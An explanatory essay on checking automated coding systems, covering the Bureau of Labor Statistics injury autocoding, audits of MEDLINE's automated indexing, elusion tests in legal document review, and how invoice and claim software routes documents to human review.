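The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about workplace injuries and receives hundreds of thousands of short descriptions a year. In a typical one, a sanitation worker slipped while mopping a gym floor and fractured an arm. Each description gets up to six codes, for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the object that caused the harm (the "source") and sometimes a second object. Staff assigned every code until 2014, when software began assigning some of the occupation codes.

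To test the software, the Bureau built an answer key, or gold standard, described in Alexander Measure's *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (2017). The Bureau drew 1,000 cases at random from the 2011 survey and hid the existing codes. Three experts in different regions then coded each case independently, and experts in the national office settled the disagreements. On average, two regional experts agreed only 70.4% of the time. Some cases have no obvious answer. A "firefighter/paramedic", for example, fits two occupation codes, and the rules allow only one.

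The Bureau also scored its own staff against the gold standard, using the codes they had originally assigned:

| Code | Staff, after all the usual reviews | Software in use in 2017 | Proposed neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |

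The software gives a probability with each code, and the Bureau needed a threshold above which to accept it. The method appears in a later presentation by Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*:

1. Pick a threshold between 0 and 100%.
2. Use the software's code if its probability is above the threshold, and the staff's code otherwise.
3. Compare the resulting mixture of codes with the gold standard.
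4. Repeat for other thresholds and keep the one that gives the best overall quality.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| Software's confidence | Cases | Software correct | Staff correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 500 | 475 | 400 |
| 60% to 90% | 300 | 225 | 195 |
| Below 60% | 200 | 70 | 90 |

At a 90% threshold, the mixture contains 475 + 195 + 90 = 760 correct codes. A 60% threshold gives 790, and accepting everything gives 770. The Bureau would choose 60%, although 100 of the 800 software codes it would then accept (12.5%) are wrong.

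The Bureau's method accepts a doubtful code whenever a person would probably do worse and, unlike selective prediction, sets no limit on the error rate in the accepted tier. Accepting doubtful codes this way makes sense only if someone has measured how accurately people code. A company replacing clerks who type in invoices could use the same method, but it would also have to measure the clerks' accuracy.

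Measure reports that the software's probabilities were close to its true accuracy. As in selective prediction, the search for a threshold doesn't depend on accurate probabilities, but it does need a large enough gold standard. A sample of 1,000 is enough to compare software with staff overall, but the occupation system the Bureau adopted for 2019 has 867 detailed occupations, so an average occupation would have about one case. The software could get a rare occupation wrong every time without visibly affecting the result.

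### Who checks the automatic codes

The presentation advises agencies to move slowly, keep people involved, and "hold back a sample of cases and continually reassess", but it gives no results from such a sample. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a handbook chapter from October 2020, state and regional staff are instructed to review and validate all automatic codes.

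A person is supposed to look at every code before the Bureau uses it, so the automated share is not the same as coverage. That is more checking than most companies could afford. But staff who see the software's code first may accept a plausible mistake, as reviewers did in several earlier experiments. The blind procedure used to create the gold standard avoids this, and the Bureau could repeat it on new cases. With 1,000 new cases a year, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in the accuracy of occupation codes, but would usually miss a two-point fall.

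### Why the automated share fell

The Bureau does publish how much of the coding the software does. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025):

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 14% | 25% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% | 71% |
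| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 50% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% | 84% |

The table includes no explanation for the fall in 2020, but COVID-19 is an obvious candidate. The National Safety Council counts 390,020 cases that year in a catch-all category for viral diseases that had been empty since 2016. COVID-19 had no code of its own, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics also used general codes for the part of the body, the event and the source. Software trained on earlier injuries would have seen hardly any similar cases, so its confidence in coding the COVID-19 cases was probably low.

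This explanation doesn't fit the occupation codes very well. The share assigned by software fell by 25 points, more than for any other type of code, even though catching COVID-19 doesn't change a worker's occupation. Staff may have coded the COVID-19 cases entirely by hand, which would have lowered the software's share in every column. A change in the occupation system is a less likely cause, because the new system already applied to the 2019 data, when the software assigned 90% of occupation codes.

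The fall in 2023 is easier to explain. A revised set of injury codes took effect with that year's data, and the automated share dropped by 8 to 23 percentage points for each type of injury code. Occupation has a separate classification, and its automated share rose from 83% to 89%. Measure had warned in 2017 that new classifications might force a return to manual coding until the Bureau had enough new examples for training. The timing closely matches that warning, though it is only circumstantial evidence.

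A fall in the automated share can mean that a threshold is working, because it sends unfamiliar cases to people. A recovery is also hard to interpret, because the Bureau switched to a new kind of neural network in 2021, according to Oh (2024) in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, so the figures before and after that year describe different systems. The share measures how many codes the software assigned, not how many were right.

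Manual work can also grow suddenly. When the automated share of occupation codes fell from 90% to 65%, the share left to staff rose from 10% to 35%. The same drop at the invoice company would increase its review queue from 10,000 invoices a month to 35,000. Managers would be tempted to move reviewers from the random sample to the queue, even though the sample matters most when the documents have changed.

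### Indexing medical articles

MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical research, labels articles with headings from a fixed list, so a search for the heading "myocardial infarction" can find papers that use only the term "heart attack". Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, describe how software took over this indexing. In 2002 it began suggesting headings to the library's indexers, and by 2022 a rule-based system was indexing all journals. A neural network replaced that system in 2024. Most articles now get headings within one business day, whereas manual indexing could take months.

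The National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024), which announced the neural network, reports that people still review roughly a third of automatically indexed articles. Staff concentrate on the articles that matter most to users, such as systematic reviews, clinical trials and papers about genes or proteins. The announcement doesn't mention a random check of the other two-thirds.

The library did test the new system on a random sample of about 40,000 citations from 2017 to 2022. It compared the headings with those chosen by people and reported an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of assigned headings that match) with recall (the share of the human headings that the software found):

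F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score rose from 58% under the old system to 74% under the new one. If precision and recall were both 74%, about a quarter of the software's headings would differ from the human ones, and the software would miss about a quarter of the headings people chose.

Human indexing is an imperfect standard for scoring here, because the indexers had been seeing software suggestions for years. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* (Wilson, 2025) cites research showing that their use of the suggestions rose from about 16% in 2002 to 62% in 2014. The indexers may have accepted some mistaken suggestions, and a newer system that repeats those mistakes would be scored as correct. The test citations also come from the same years as part of the training data, so the score is a weaker measure of performance on new topics.

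### What librarians found in the unreviewed records

Other organisations could copy the library's practice of labelling each record to show whether software indexed it alone, a person reviewed the software's headings, or people did all the indexing. These labels allowed outsiders to sample the records that nobody had checked.

Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, took 50 random unreviewed records from each of 20 working days in February and March 2023, when the old system was in use. For each record, two librarians wrote down the article's main concepts before seeing the headings, then judged whether the headings covered them. After excluding 287 records that had too little information or were outside clinical health, the researchers had 711.

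They found at least one deficiency in 334 of these, or 47%, with a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 51%. In 307 records, an important concept was missing. Some headings were plainly wrong. A paper about older patients without cancer received a heading for cancer, and one about chronic urticaria, abbreviated in the paper to CU, received a heading for copper.

The sample was random and the librarians worked blind, so this is good evidence that many unreviewed records had problems, but weaker evidence that automation caused them. The librarians were experienced searchers but not trained indexers, and they didn't first agree on what each article's main concepts were. They also didn't judge any human-indexed records by the same standard. Given how often the injury experts disagreed, many human-indexed records would probably fail too if one missing concept were enough to fail a record.

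Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025), in *Filtering failure*, compared the different kinds of indexing. Researchers who collect medical evidence often use a search filter that removes any record labelled as being about animals but not humans. The filter wrongly removes a human study if it has the animal label but lacks the human one. The librarians ran a standard search for randomised trials and looked for human studies among the 2021 and 2022 records that the filter had removed. Ostapyk and Epp (2025), in *Still a filtering failure?*, later repeated the test on records from the new system.

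| How the record was indexed | Records removed by the filter | Human studies among them | Randomised trials with patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, unreviewed | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.4%) |
| Old system, reviewed by people | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.2%) |
| People only | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| New system, unreviewed | 2,285 | 25 (1.1%) | 0 |

Under the old system, the filter wrongly removed trials with patients about seven times as often when software alone had indexed them as when people had. In 32 of the 205 human studies, the likely cause was that the abstract mentioned earlier animal research. There were no such cases among the studies indexed only by people.

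The difference between reviewed and unreviewed records doesn't show how many errors the review corrected, because the library chose which records to review, and those may have been easier or harder to label than the rest. The comparison between the old and new systems is more convincing, since both groups are unreviewed records and the search was the same. The new system's rate is even lower than that of human indexing, though the articles come from different years.

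Wilson examined 1,705 records that the software had placed under the heading for apple trees and found that 135 of them, or 7.9%, were wrong. Most of the errors came from figures of speech, such as "bad apples" or "comparing apples to oranges", 23 came from the company Apple, and one came from a paper that mentioned Isaac Newton. Because "apple" has many other uses, the error rate for an ordinary heading is probably lower.

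Only 82 of the 1,705 records came from the new system, and all were correct. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is still 3.6%. But the old system's error rate on recent articles was 5% to 6%, and at 5% there would be only a 1.5% chance of getting all 82 records right, so the improvement is probably real. Giustini and colleagues attribute the 135 errors to the new system, but Wilson's own figures contradict this.

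### What the targeted review missed

Even if the library's reviewers had checked their chosen records perfectly, they could have learned nothing about the deficiencies in 47% of the unreviewed clinical records. This is verification bias again, but here subject and article type, instead of a confidence score, determined which records were reviewed. Choosing articles by their importance to users is a sensible way to reduce harm, but it doesn't direct reviewers to the articles that the software handles worst.

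Clinical trials are now among the library's priorities for review, but the trials that the filter removed suggest that staff could miss some of them. If staff find trials by the software's labels, they may never see one that the software labeled as an animal study. A company processing invoices would have the same problem if it reviewed all invoices above $10,000 and the model read $50,000 as $5,000.

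Later changes to the records give some idea of what human review does. Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026), in *Characterizing curation*, repeatedly downloaded all 25,439 records added over five days to PubMed, the public search service that includes MEDLINE, to look for changes. People reviewed 1,084 records that had first been indexed automatically and changed the headings in 23% of them. They completely re-indexed another 110, and the headings changed in every one. These percentages aren't error rates for the whole system, because the library chose which records to review or re-index. Reviewers may also have missed mistakes in headings they left unchanged.

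The tests of the new system cover one search filter and one heading. They don't show how often the system leaves out an article's main concepts, which was by far the most common problem in the random audit of the old system. Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026), in *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, describe a repeat of that audit on a random sample from the new system, this time with screeners agreeing on the main concepts first. The results were not yet available in June 2026.

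### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers routinely check a filter's discards, as the librarians did. In a large US lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and files for documents relevant to the case. Lawyers label some examples, software ranks the rest, and the lawyers read only the documents above a cut-off. In an elusion test, they also read a random sample of the documents below the cut-off. The elusion rate is the share of all documents below the cut-off that are relevant.

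The rate leads to an estimate of recall, here the share of all relevant documents that the review found:

recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + elusion rate × documents set aside)

Suppose a company has a million documents. The software sets aside 900,000, and lawyers read the other 100,000 and find 40,000 relevant ones. They then read 1,500 of the set-aside documents, chosen at random, and find 12 relevant, an elusion rate of 0.8%. At that rate, the software has set aside an estimated 7,200 relevant documents, and recall is 40,000 / 47,200, or 85%. The 95% interval for the elusion rate is 0.41% to 1.39%, which puts recall between 76% and 91%.

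A low elusion rate says little when relevant documents are rare. Compare that case with another of the same size in which only 2,000 documents are relevant and the lawyers have found half of them:

| | Many relevant documents | Few relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the lawyers | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Left among the 900,000 set aside | 7,200 | 1,000 |
| Elusion rate | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| Recall | 85% | 50% |
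| Relevant documents expected in a sample of 1,500 | 12 | 1.7 |

The second review has an elusion rate seven times lower, but it missed half the relevant documents. Its sample has a 19% chance of containing no relevant documents. The lawyers might then report an elusion rate of zero, although the 95% upper bound would be 0.2%, or about 1,800 missed documents, and recall could be as low as 36%.

To show that recall is at least 80%, the lawyers in the second case would have to establish that no more than 250 relevant documents remain among the 900,000. By the zero-error rule, they would need to sample about 10,800 of those documents and find none that are relevant. Even if the review had missed only 100 relevant documents, a sample of that size would include none of them just 30% of the time.

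Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off doesn't remove the need to sample the rest. Suppose the lawyers split their 1,500 checks evenly between the 50,000 documents nearest the cut-off and the other 850,000. If none of the 750 documents checked in the larger group is relevant, that group could still contain about 3,400 relevant documents.

The test also depends on the lawyers' judgment in two places. If they recognise only 80% of the relevant documents in the sample, the 12 they found in the first case suggest a true count of 15, and recall is 82% instead of 85%. They may also have made mistakes among the 100,000 documents they read at the start. If 2% of the 60,000 they rejected were relevant, the review missed another 1,200, and a sample drawn only from the software's discards would not include them. A full test therefore needs a second sample from the documents that people rejected.

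An invoice company can use the elusion test directly if its software sorts incoming mail and discards mail it classifies as advertising. If nearly all the discarded mail really is advertising, the company has the same problem as the lawyers in the second case.

### How commercial systems route invoices and claims

Commercial software for invoices and insurance claims usually combines a confidence cut-off with fixed rules. A typical system works like this:

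1. The model extracts the fields and attaches a score to each.
2. The software compares each score with a cut-off, which the customer may be able to set separately for important fields such as the total.
3. It applies rules that ignore the scores. It may hold an invoice if the amounts don't add up, the supplier isn't on the register, the invoice number has appeared before, or the total is above a limit.
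4. If any required field fails, the document goes to a person. Otherwise it goes straight through to payment or to the next stage of the claim.

None of these steps randomly samples the documents that skip review. To get a random sample, a customer has to add a step that sends a fixed share of those documents to a reviewer, regardless of their scores.

Vendors often advertise the proportion of work that needs no human attention, and here too the figure depends on the unit counted. If each invoice has ten required fields that pass their cut-offs independently, a system that automates "95% of fields" could still send about 40% of invoices to a person, since only about 60% would have all ten fields pass (0.95^10).

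The accuracy figures are harder to check. A vendor that claims 99.9% accuracy in live use needs some way of finding the errors in released documents. Without a random sample, it usually has to rely on complaints and later corrections, which are incomplete and biased. Suppose a system releases 80,000 invoices and 800 of them are wrong. In 100 cases the company underpays the supplier, and 80 of those suppliers complain. In the other 700, it overpays or records the cost in the wrong place, and nobody reports the error. The 80 known errors suggest 99.9% accuracy, but the true figure is 99%.

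Insurance claims have a similar bias. A customer may appeal a wrongful refusal but has little reason to report an overpayment. Processing a claim also means deciding what the policy covers, not just reading a form, so a vendor's accuracy at reading dates and amounts is no evidence that the coverage decisions are right.

No public auditor's report or peer-reviewed field study appears to give the error rate among invoices or claims that a commercial system released without review. The research described earlier doesn't give this rate either, because Gurram, Kumar and the OCBC team tested their systems on documents with known answers rather than live payments.

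A lack of published failures is not reassuring either, since companies have little reason to publicise their payment errors. The 47% figure for MEDLINE exists because the records were public and were labelled to show which ones nobody had checked. Outsiders have no such access to a company's invoices, so a customer who wants to know the error rate will have to draw the sample itself or insist on a contractual right to do so.
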